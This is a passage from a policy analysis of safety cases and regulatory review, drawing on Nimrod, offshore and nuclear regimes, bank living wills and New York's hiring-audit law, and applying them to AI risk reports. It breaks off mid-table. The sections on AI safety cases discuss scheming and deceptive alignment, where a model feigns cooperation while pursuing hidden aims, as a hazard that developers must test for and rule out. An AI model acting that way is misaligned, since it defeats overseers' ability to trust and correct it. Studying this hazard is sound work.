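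Peter Wilkinson spent ten years in Britain's offshore regulator, part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and helped develop the safety case regime. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he argues that detailed rules alone would not have been enough, because technology changed too fast and installations varied too much. Some are fixed steel platforms, others are floating rigs or ships, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in their equipment. Cullen therefore wanted fixed rules on some matters and general goals on others. The law prescribes what a safety case must cover, the operator chooses the arguments, and the regulator challenges them.

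The general goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a £50,000 valve would remove most of the remaining risk of a fire, the operator should fit it even if the platform already meets its numerical risk target. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires nothing more of a developer whose model stays below the developer's own threshold.

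Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells its inspectors to check that a safety case is complete, intelligible, valid, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward-looking. A valid case describes the plant as it is now, including all modifications to the original design. An integrated case covers what the plant depends on from outside, such as electricity from the grid. A balanced case states its weak points openly, preferably in the summary, where managers will see them. The ONR also distinguishes a technically sound case from a useful one, because the people who run the plant may be unable to find their way around a document that specialists admire.

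The British military's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, tells reviewers to ask which safeguards are weak, who is responsible for each, why the risk is tolerable despite the weakness, and whether incident reports since the last review support the estimates. These questions would also be useful for reviewing an AI developer's safety case. The Military Aviation Authority must formally accept the case before an aircraft enters service, and the officer responsible for the aircraft reports on it every year after that. The armed forces tightened their approach after a safety case failed badly.

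### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The most likely cause of the Nimrod's loss was fuel that overflowed during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The danger built up over 20 years, as the makers fitted one part of the duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave writes in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* that the safety case was the best opportunity to catch these flaws, and that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

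Work on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

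BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. At meetings in 2004 it gave the ministry's team the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept quiet about how much it had left undone.

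The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. The team then classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. In November 2004, four months before the project ended, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a warning.

He traces much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, 30 years without a particular kind of fire show only that it probably happens less than once every ten years, assuming the fleet flies about as much each year. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so the record showed only that a fire that depended on it probably happened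 less than once every four years.

BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, since most of the wreckage disappeared, although British and American accident investigators both supported the main findings. But it doesn't excuse the safety case, because H73 needed a proper assessment whether or not it destroyed this aircraft.

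Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases and make them shorter and more relevant. His six principles, listed in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, were that a safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would no longer start by assuming safety. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, he told an oil industry audience in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The new name was an exception; the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues, and its manual still describes safety cases.

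### How paper safety looks on the page

A reader of the finished Nimrod case could not have known that QinetiQ had skipped the reports, but anyone who compared the drafts could have seen H73 change from "Open" to "Tolerable" and asked what new evidence justified it. Most of the other signs in this table come from the ONR's list of faults its inspectors have found. The AI examples are invented.

| Sign | In industry | In an AI risk report |
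|---|---|---|
| A hazard changes status without good evidence | H73 goes from "Open" to "Tolerable" | A way of misusing the model is "under investigation" in May and "acceptable" in June, with no test in between |
| An assumption turns into a fact | An early chapter assumes that one fire can't reach two safety systems, and later chapters rely on this | "We assume that monitoring catches most attacks" becomes "monitoring catches most attacks" |
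| One safety margin covers several weaknesses | Engineers make a cautious estimate because the data are poor, then use the same caution to excuse a weak component | A developer raises its risk estimate because it ran few tests, then cites the higher figure to excuse poor monitoring |
| Expert judgement always supports the author | No expert ever concludes that the plant needs improvement | Every panel finds the safeguards adequate |
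| Problems move into a plan | The authors promise "further work" without a date | "We will continue to strengthen our safeguards" |

Reviewers can find most of these faults without specialist knowledge, though it takes patience. To find the second, they have to trace a claim back to where it first appears, which may be hundreds of pages earlier.

The military manual warns of an "apologetic" safety case, in which people assemble "the best argument we can create from the evidence we have" instead of starting with the claim and working out what evidence it needs. This fault is likely when a team writes the case for a system that already exists. In an AI report, the sign would be a long list of standard tests that the developer runs on every model, with none designed for the particular danger and no mention of any gaps.

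The HSE has found similar problems in the cases it reviewed. Some contained assertions instead of arguments, or relied on data of uncertain origin. Some failed to identify major hazards, so nobody studied them. Poor cases also dealt badly with software and human behaviour, which is discouraging for AI safety cases.

In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also complains about length, obscure language and audits that examine only procedure. His review accused report writers of padding their reports to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor". These are weaker signs of a bad safety case than a missing hazard or an unexplained change of status, because a contractor can also write a short, clear document that is wrong.

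### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Britain has had no offshore fire on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 rules, but this is weak evidence that they work. Suppose such disasters had previously happened once every 20 years on average. Even if the rules had changed nothing, the chance of having none in the following 34 years would be about 18 per cent. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after about 60 years. The rules were also only one of several changes after the fire. Others included a new regulator and, no doubt, much greater fear of another disaster.

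Smaller events should be more informative than major accidents because they happen more often. However, Wilkinson points out that a company's record on ordinary injuries doesn't correlate with its control of major hazards, presumably because preventing falls takes different work from preventing explosions. Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, since Piper Alpha began with one. But the HSE's offshore statistics that Wilkinson cites start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they contain no figures from before it. A fall in leaks since then could also have come from better equipment or the closure of old platforms.

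Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, writing a safety case was the first time anyone had thought about the operation in such a structured way. Views about safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

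This supports the idea that organisations can learn from a compulsory document. But Vectra reviewed the *perceived* benefits, and people who have worked hard on a safety case may overrate it, as participants in environmental assessments may. Wilkinson is hardly neutral either, since he helped build the British regime and later designed Australia's.

The evidence that safety cases do harm is no stronger than the evidence that they help. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures don't support her claim. Even if she is right, governments may tend to require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous, which would make the comparison unfair. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins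 (2020), who study safety cases, point out that one could question the effectiveness of any safety activity in the same way.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson's more important argument, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that the people who write a safety case are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. If a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will tend to find reasons why it is.

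This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a safe system has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five tests, and an unsafe one has a 50 per cent chance. The system being assessed passes three and fails two. These results are about four times as likely if the system is unsafe. But an engineer who expects it to be safe may decide that the two failures were faults in the tests. The three remaining passes are about six times as likely if the system is safe, so the engineer reaches the opposite conclusion, even though every sentence in the report may still be true.

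Habli and colleagues call this criticism credible, but they reject another common one, that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Timing does affect the bias, though. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that writing the case after the design is complete adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe, since an unfavourable finding at that stage may mean rebuilding something rather than just changing a drawing.

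One remedy is to make authors look for evidence against their own claim. The ONR tells inspectors to expect a discussion of uncertainty and weakness, and to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". This helps, but authors who believe in their system may choose objections they can easily answer. Outsiders have less reason to be gentle, which is why Wilkinson puts more weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator and criticises Leveson for neglecting it. On Nimrod, neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ provided that challenge, though both should have.

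Leveson prefers a required process to an argument that the company constructs as it chooses. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers about a newspaper article, she wrote that following such a process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't select what to tell the regulator. She has a point, since an engineer can't quietly leave out failures if the law requires a named test and its full results.

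But people still have to judge whether they have met a requirement. Replying to Leveson in the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why confirmation bias didn't badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator, often while working for the manufacturer. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 weaken this retort, because a congressional investigation criticised how much of the checking the regulator had delegated to Boeing. They don't support Leveson either, because Boeing had gone through a required certification process.

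A required process also works only for hazards that the rule-makers know about. Wilkinson notes that Leveson's comparison is with American nuclear submarines, which come in a few classes and belong to a single navy. Leveson may disagree with other engineers less than it seems. According to *Fwd*, one participant's summary of the discussion, both sides accept that safety work needs strong review, but Leveson thinks that strict rules make the review easier.

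### The same dispute over AI

Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of AI safety cases is nearly the same as Leveson's. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes him objecting to "putting researchers in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He also expects safety cases that accept a higher level of risk to have only small effects on companies, especially the less responsible ones.

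He also doubts that companies could write a good case at all. In his January 2025 essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he considers future systems that outperform the best human experts. A convincing case for such a system would have to show that the most capable governments couldn't steal it, and he thinks no company is likely to achieve this within four years. The case would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing other aims. He argues that known methods are unlikely to produce enough evidence for that.

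If he is right, a law that demanded a high-assurance case would either stop the launch or, under a weak regulator, encourage paper safety. Greenblatt would prefer developers to publish risk reports. His proposal resembles Haddon-Cave's risk cases, which also don't start by assuming that a system is safe. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and similarly thought that hospitals might do better to use them to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

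Feakins and colleagues are unpersuaded, and note that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, although its decision doesn't show that the idea is bad. They mainly reply that his complaint doesn't apply to a proper safety case, and they sketch one. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, it lists two hazards, deceptive alignment (much the same as scheming) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must provide evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment.

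For the weapons hazard, they suggest how each step might lead to the next. A model learns dangerous facts because its training data contain them, and nobody can remove them all. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer then records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.

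With this approach, an early finding can still change the training data. It doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, however, because the people writing such a case are still arguing that the system is safe, and the sketch doesn't say how much each step would reduce the risk. Habli, who had called confirmation bias a credible concern in 2020, co-wrote the reply. Both sides seem to agree that the bias is real but disagree about whether good method can contain it.

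### What AI regulators would have to do without

An engineer writing an offshore safety case knows broadly how platforms fail, for example when leaking gas catches fire and traps people. Feakins and colleagues admit that nobody has settled which events a frontier AI safety case should cover. Some researchers include only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while others also count a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Some AI hazards also differ from accidents because they involve an attacker, who will look for another way in if one safeguard holds. Engineers have traditionally written separate cases for safety and security, and they have found it hard to apply the methods of one to the other.

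Offshore engineers can also use failure records from many similar parts. If a certain leak happens once in 10 years, 1 leak in 50 catches fire, and 1 fire in 20 traps the crew, then the crew would be trapped once in 10,000 years on average. Each number may be wrong, but the regulator can ask where it came from.

An AI developer can usually measure only the first part of such a chain. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reduced scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues cite this work and suggest that a developer could record the remainder as its residual risk. But there are no records of how often scheming in real use leads to serious harm. Without them, nobody can turn "under 1 per cent" into an expected number of disasters, or judge whether it is low enough.

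Platforms and aircraft stay in service for decades, so their operators can improve a safety case over many years. The Nimrod case took nearly four years to write, and a frontier developer may release several models in less time. The variety of AI models favours safety cases over detailed rules, as Wilkinson thinks variety did offshore. But models change so quickly that each case will soon be out of date, and developers will be tempted to copy the last one. A stable design does not guarantee an accurate case either, since the Nimrod's worst hazard came from modifications that had been in service for years.

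Experienced assessors of AI safety cases are also scarce. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation can warn its inspectors about common faults because it has read many nuclear safety cases. No regulator has yet judged enough frontier AI cases to do the same, and Feakins and colleagues found that none of the research they examined on AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed. AI assessors also lack a technical standard like the one carmakers have, which lets an assessor work out what a particular system must do.

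This shortage is probably easier to fix than the lack of failure data. Wilkinson was a factory inspector before he moved to offshore regulation in 1991, when the safety case regime was still being developed. He thinks the regime depends on good regulators, and observes that British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher status and better pay than American ones. AI regulators could similarly recruit assessors from nuclear power or aviation, who would recognise an unsupported claim even if they needed help with the technology.

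## How a reviewer's powers and penalties affect depth

An assessor who finds a serious gap in a risk report can do little about it unless the law lets the regulator respond. The law can let the regulator store the reports it receives, comment on them, demand a better version, or refuse permission for the activity until the report is good enough. Staff costs and delays both increase as these powers get stronger, but they rise at different points.

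### What each power costs

Suppose an AI regulator receives 20 model reports a year. If it only files them, one clerk can do the work in a few days and no launch has to wait. A court or a journalist can still consult the reports after an accident, but a developer that expects nobody to read its report has little reason to write a good one.

To comment on the reports, the regulator needs people who understand them. If two specialists spend two months on each, the work takes 80 person-months a year, or about seven full-time staff. Comments help developers that want to improve, but others can ignore them, as Pornhub did when its auditor rejected its reasoning about age checks.

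Demanding a better version takes only a little more staff time. If the regulator sends back half the reports, and the same two specialists need another month to review each revised one, the total rises to 100 person-months, or between eight and nine staff. The regulator also has to say what an adequate report would contain and be ready to defend that standard in court.

A regulator that can refuse permission needs about the same number of reviewers, but the launch has to wait for them, as an offshore operator has to wait for acceptance of its safety case. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, a two-month review delays $200 million of revenue. That gives the developer equally strong reasons to get the report right the first time and to press the regulator for quick approval. A regulator can also approve an inadequate plan. BP's regulator approved a spill plan that didn't cover a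 deepwater blowout, and a company can cite such an approval in its defence after an accident.

A regulator needs many more staff once it starts reading the reports, but delays increase greatly only when developers must wait for its answer before launching. A power to send reports back therefore requires staff to read them but doesn't have to delay the launch.

### Living wills

American bank regulators have used that power repeatedly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, usually called living wills, which describe how the bank could go through a quick, orderly bankruptcy if it failed. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, judge the plans. If both agencies find that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they can order the bank to correct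 it, and restrict its business if it doesn't.

| Date | Plans judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 11 | The FDIC alone found all 11 not credible |
| April 2016 | 8 | Both agencies rejected five; one agency alone rejected two; one had only lesser faults |
| December 2016 | 5 corrected plans | Four banks had fixed their deficiencies; Wells Fargo had fixed one of three |
| April 2017 | Wells Fargo's second correction | Fixed |
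| December 2017 | 8 | No deficiencies; four plans had lesser faults |
| December 2019 | 8 | No deficiencies; six plans had lesser faults |
| June 2024 | 8 | Four plans had faults; the FDIC alone considered Citigroup's a deficiency |

The 2014 round had little formal effect because the Federal Reserve told the banks to improve their plans but didn't join the FDIC's finding. In 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) records that only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Requiring both agencies to agree protects a bank from one unusually harsh reviewer, but it also spared these two banks the threat of restrictions even though an expert agency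 had found each plan inadequate.

Each of the five rejected banks got a letter listing its deficiencies and how it had to address them. According to American Banker's *Megabanks bomb living will tests only Citi passes*, the problems included access to cash, services shared among a bank's companies, and the governance for triggering a failure. The banks had until 1 October, a little over five months, to correct the problems.

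Wells Fargo did not fix two of its deficiencies in time, which the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) names as "shared services" and "legal entity rationalization". The second means arranging a group's companies so that someone could separate or sell them in a crisis. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. If its next attempt in March 2017 also fell short, they would cap the assets of its non-bank and broker-dealer businesses at their September 2016 level. If the bank still hadn't complied after two years, they could force it to sell parts of itself.

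The Federal Reserve (2017) lifted the restrictions on 24 April, a little over four months after imposing them. It isn't clear how much they had hurt Wells Fargo, since a ban on acquisitions affects only a bank that wants to make one. The bank was also facing a scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission, so it had other reasons to please its regulators. But the next steps would have been expensive for almost any bank, and a bank can't budget for a forced sale as it can for a fine.

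No bank's plan has failed the joint test since then. The plans may have improved, or the banks may have learned what the reviewers want. The agencies were also judging corrections they had asked for themselves. None of the eight banks has failed, so nobody has had to use one of these plans.

Even this regime was slow. The agencies took nine months to judge the plans the banks filed in July 2015. A bank filing every year would have had about three months to act on the comments before its next plan was due. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a longer interval between filings for this reason. The GAO also urged the agencies to publish the framework they used to decide whether a plan was credible. They published one the day after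 the GAO's report, so banks could see the standard before writing their 2017 plans.

### The Silicon Valley Bank test

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, about three months after filing its first resolution plan. It had filed under a separate FDIC rule for individual banks, not under the Dodd-Frank process in which regulators found fault with Wells Fargo, so its failure is evidence about a related regime. The plan was meant to help the FDIC deal with the bank after it failed and could not have stopped depositors from withdrawing their money.

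The plan was poor by that standard. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) cites officials who said the plan didn't list potential buyers for the whole bank or its parts, and didn't detail the bank's cash needs or how it would communicate in a crisis. The FDIC had not told the bank about any of these gaps. A first review took about four months, and the bank failed before the FDIC had finished. The division that normally winds up failed banks first saw the plan on 9 March, the day before the failure.

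The FDIC found a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank 16 days after it closed. Thomas Hoenig, a former vice-chair of the FDIC, called it a "chaotic resolution at best" in *Lessons on bank resolution, from Silicon Valley to Zurich* (2023). First Republic was on the third version of its plan when it failed on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it that day. Officials thought Silicon Valley Bank's plan was less mature because it hadn't been through several rounds of review. That is plausible, but the sales are not a fair comparison of the two plans, because the FDIC had one day's notice that Silicon Valley Bank might fail, whereas First Republic had been losing deposits since March.

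The rounds of review were missing partly because the FDIC had suspended the filing requirement in November 2018 while it considered changing the rule. It restored the requirement for banks with at least $100 billion in assets in January 2021. Without the suspension, Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed its first plan in 2019. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had never filed a plan, and its first was due in June 2023.

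The FDIC was also short of reviewers. When filing resumed, 22 banks had to file by 1 December 2022 (the FDIC's website lists 21 plans). At the end of February 2023, 28 of the 97 posts in the branch that reviewed the plans were vacant, though the FDIC had approved 13 of the 97 only the previous December. The team that handled the plans asked for 16 more permanent posts for 2023 and got 11.

Authorising more posts doesn't guarantee more reviewers either. In the wider division for large institutions, authorised posts rose from 341 at the end of 2022 to 369 a year later, but staff numbers fell from 286 to 285. The division had aimed to halve its vacancies, but people left as others joined. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to fill its posts, because it would be competing for staff with the companies it supervises.

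More reviewers might have told Silicon Valley Bank sooner what its plan lacked, but the bank would still have needed time to write a better one. Spreading the deadlines over the year would have helped, with little downside. Suppose 22 reports each need three person-months of work and the regulator has 11 reviewers. If all the reports arrive on one day, the reviewers need six months to finish them. If the reports arrive evenly, about two a month, the reviewers can start each one as it arrives.

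In July 2024 the FDIC also changed its rules to require large banks to periodically test the capabilities they describe, such as filling an online data room with the information a buyer would need. A reviewer can learn more from watching a bank do this than from reading its assurance that it can.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City chose a much weaker arrangement for software that screens job applicants. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. They don't have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

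The audits report impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to report 0.7 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (3 per cent). The rates were about the same among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

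These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them has to publish an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing on a website:

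- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It notifies applicants by email or post instead of on its website.
- It has posted the documents where people can't find them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

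The city depended on complaints to find violations, and by September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so the lack of complaints isn't reassuring. New York's State Comptroller later found that complaints could also fail to reach the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department.

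DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 and came out in December 2025. The department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but even if half were mistaken, the department would have missed several.

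The department accepted most of the recommendations, including those for interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Like the FDIC, it plans to rely less on reading documents alone. It has also gained money and staff under a commissioner who favours enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), though it isn't yet clear how much of this will go to overseeing hiring tools.

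### What a thin report costs

A company deciding how much analysis to do can compare the cost of the analysis with the expected penalty for leaving it out. That penalty is *F* × *d* × *s*, where *F* is the fine, *d* is the chance that a regulator notices a thin report, and *s* is the chance that the regulator then fines the company.

Suppose serious analysis of a new model would cost a developer $3 million more than a thin report. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing that the report is thin, and a 50 per cent chance of punishing the company if it does, so the overall chance of punishment is 5 per cent. The developer's yearly turnover is $20 billion.

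| | Fine capped at $1 million | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty at the maximum | $50,000 | $30 million |
| Chance of punishment at which analysis pays for itself | Impossible | 0.5 per cent |

With fines capped at $1 million, the developer saves $3 million by writing a thin report and faces an expected fine of $50,000. Better detection can't make the analysis worth doing, because even a guaranteed $1 million fine is less than the analysis costs. If the fine is a percentage of turnover, the analysis is worth doing even if the regulator catches only one thin report in 200.

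A fine at the $1 million cap could still matter to a small company, for which it might be a year's profit, but California fines only large developers. A prosecutor might try to count several violations in one report. Even 40 violations, each fined at the maximum, would give an expected penalty of only $2 million in this example.

The maximum fine also poorly predicts what a regulator will charge. If the regulator usually imposes a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty under the turnover rule falls from $30 million to $3 million, which only equals the cost of the analysis. The European Commission's €200 million fine on Temu for a poor assessment probably did more to make such a penalty believable than the statute's percentage had.

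In New York City, the fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation that lasts a year costs $547,500, although the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. The chance of detection may be very low. If all 17 of the Comptroller's findings were correct and included the one problem the department found, the department had caught about 6 per cent of the problems in the audits it read. That figure excludes employers that posted nothing, because the department had no published audit of theirs to read.

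These calculations leave out reputation, customers' demands and the value of the analysis to the company. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw before launch may save far more than $3 million. The calculations also hold only if the regulator can recognise a thin report and the law penalises it. In California, a thin but truthful report may break no rule, in which case the expected penalty is close to zero whatever the maximum.

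### Whether heavier penalties produce lawyers' prose

Heavier penalties may also give companies more reason to write vaguely or disclose less. In New York City, the best evidence is what employers chose to publish. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

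*Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise employers to break the city's law because publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine, and no federal body had promised to protect employers that published their results. This is good evidence that liability for what a document reveals discourages disclosure, but not that a heavier fine for failing to publish would, since a larger and more likely fine would have made withholding results less attractive.

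The bank regulators' experience also suggests that severe penalties don't always produce evasive documents. Banks made specific changes that satisfied two agencies when they faced limits on their growth and, eventually, forced sales. But the agencies gave them specific instructions, and nobody has compared their plans with those that similar banks would have written under lighter penalties. The vaguer promises in xAI's and OpenAI's 2026 frameworks aren't evidence about the effect of heavy fines, because California's fines are small.

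A penalty's effect on depth depends largely on what it punishes. Suppose that a frank account of a model's weaknesses would add two percentage points to the developer's chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit. The expected cost of the frank report is then $13 million, with $10 million from the lawsuit and $3 million for the analysis. An expected penalty of $30 million for thin analysis would make the frank report worthwhile. But if the law punishes only false statements and broken promises, a higher fine gives the developer more reason to be vague.

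A power to demand corrections carries less of this risk, because a company can admit a weakness and fix it before any penalty applies. The four banks that corrected their plans by October 2016 faced no restrictions, although the regulators had publicly called those plans not credible six months earlier.

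## How audience, template, timing and authorship affect depth

A company has more to lose by filing a thin document if regulators can fine it or send the document back. Lawmakers also decide who may read the document, how much of its format the law prescribes, when it is due and who must write it. These choices can greatly affect its depth. Two American government departments once produced privacy assessments of very different depth under the same law, and neither faced a fine.

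### Publication and caution

In February 2005 the US State Department proposed a passport with a radio chip that machines could read without contact. The chip would carry the holder's personal details and photograph. The department saw no need to encrypt them because anyone who opened the passport could read the same details (Bamberger and Mulligan, *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, 2008). Outsiders objected. The World Privacy Forum, for example, complained in its *Public Comments* (2005) that the department had given no evidence to justify the chip and had not produced the privacy assessment that the law required. The final rule added shielding in the cover, a code that limits access to authorised readers, and encryption.

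Since January 2003, officials had been discussing the risk that strangers might secretly read the chip, so the danger the critics raised wasn't new. But once the proposal was public, the department found it much harder to leave the problem unaddressed.

Publication also makes companies cautious, and the best evidence comes from American annual reports. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies to include a section on their most significant risks. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies disclosed more risks, and that companies wrote more about the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors seemed to use the information, since market measures of each company's risk and value reflected it.

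*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) uses software to count specific items, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, as a share of all the words in a company's risk section. "We depend on certain suppliers" would score zero, while "we buy 62 per cent of our chips from one factory in Taiwan" would score well. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess the risks of the companies that wrote them. A company that explains itself clearly may be easier to analyse for other reasons too, so specific wording may not account for the whole difference.

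*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, and contained more boilerplate. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the additional length.

These results are compatible. If every company adds the same ten pages of warnings, risky companies still write more than safe ones, so an investor can learn something by comparing them, but every reader has ten more pages to get through. American securities law encourages such additions by protecting companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that were accompanied by meaningful warnings. California's SB 53 offers AI developers no similar protection for listing every risk, which may be one reason their public documents tend towards vague promises more than long lists of warnings.

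Investors also pay analysts to read companies' annual reports, because a missed risk costs money. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no such analysts to read AI developers' reports, and depend on a few watchdog groups and academics.

A law could try to get both frankness and criticism by requiring a full confidential version for the regulator and a summary for the public. The EU's Code of Practice does roughly this, although it requires a public summary only in some cases. The author can be franker in the full version because fewer people can quote it in court. But outsiders can't tell whether the summary is faithful to it, so the regulator or an auditor could publicly confirm that the summary mentions every failed test and every limit the developer exceeded. The summary could also list the headings of any withheld sections. Without such rules, the most important evidence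 may never come out. For example, the US government tested how easily strangers could read the passport chip, and three years later it still hadn't released the results.

### Fixed tests in China

Without a fixed template, a developer can choose its own risk scale, which is why the same tier meant the mildest risk in Instagram's report and the most serious in X's. China has gone much further towards a fixed template. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The company carries out the assessment itself, using a method set out in a national standard.

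The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), it is now in practice the benchmark for registering large models. The standard lists 31 risks and sets these tests of a model's answers.

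| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
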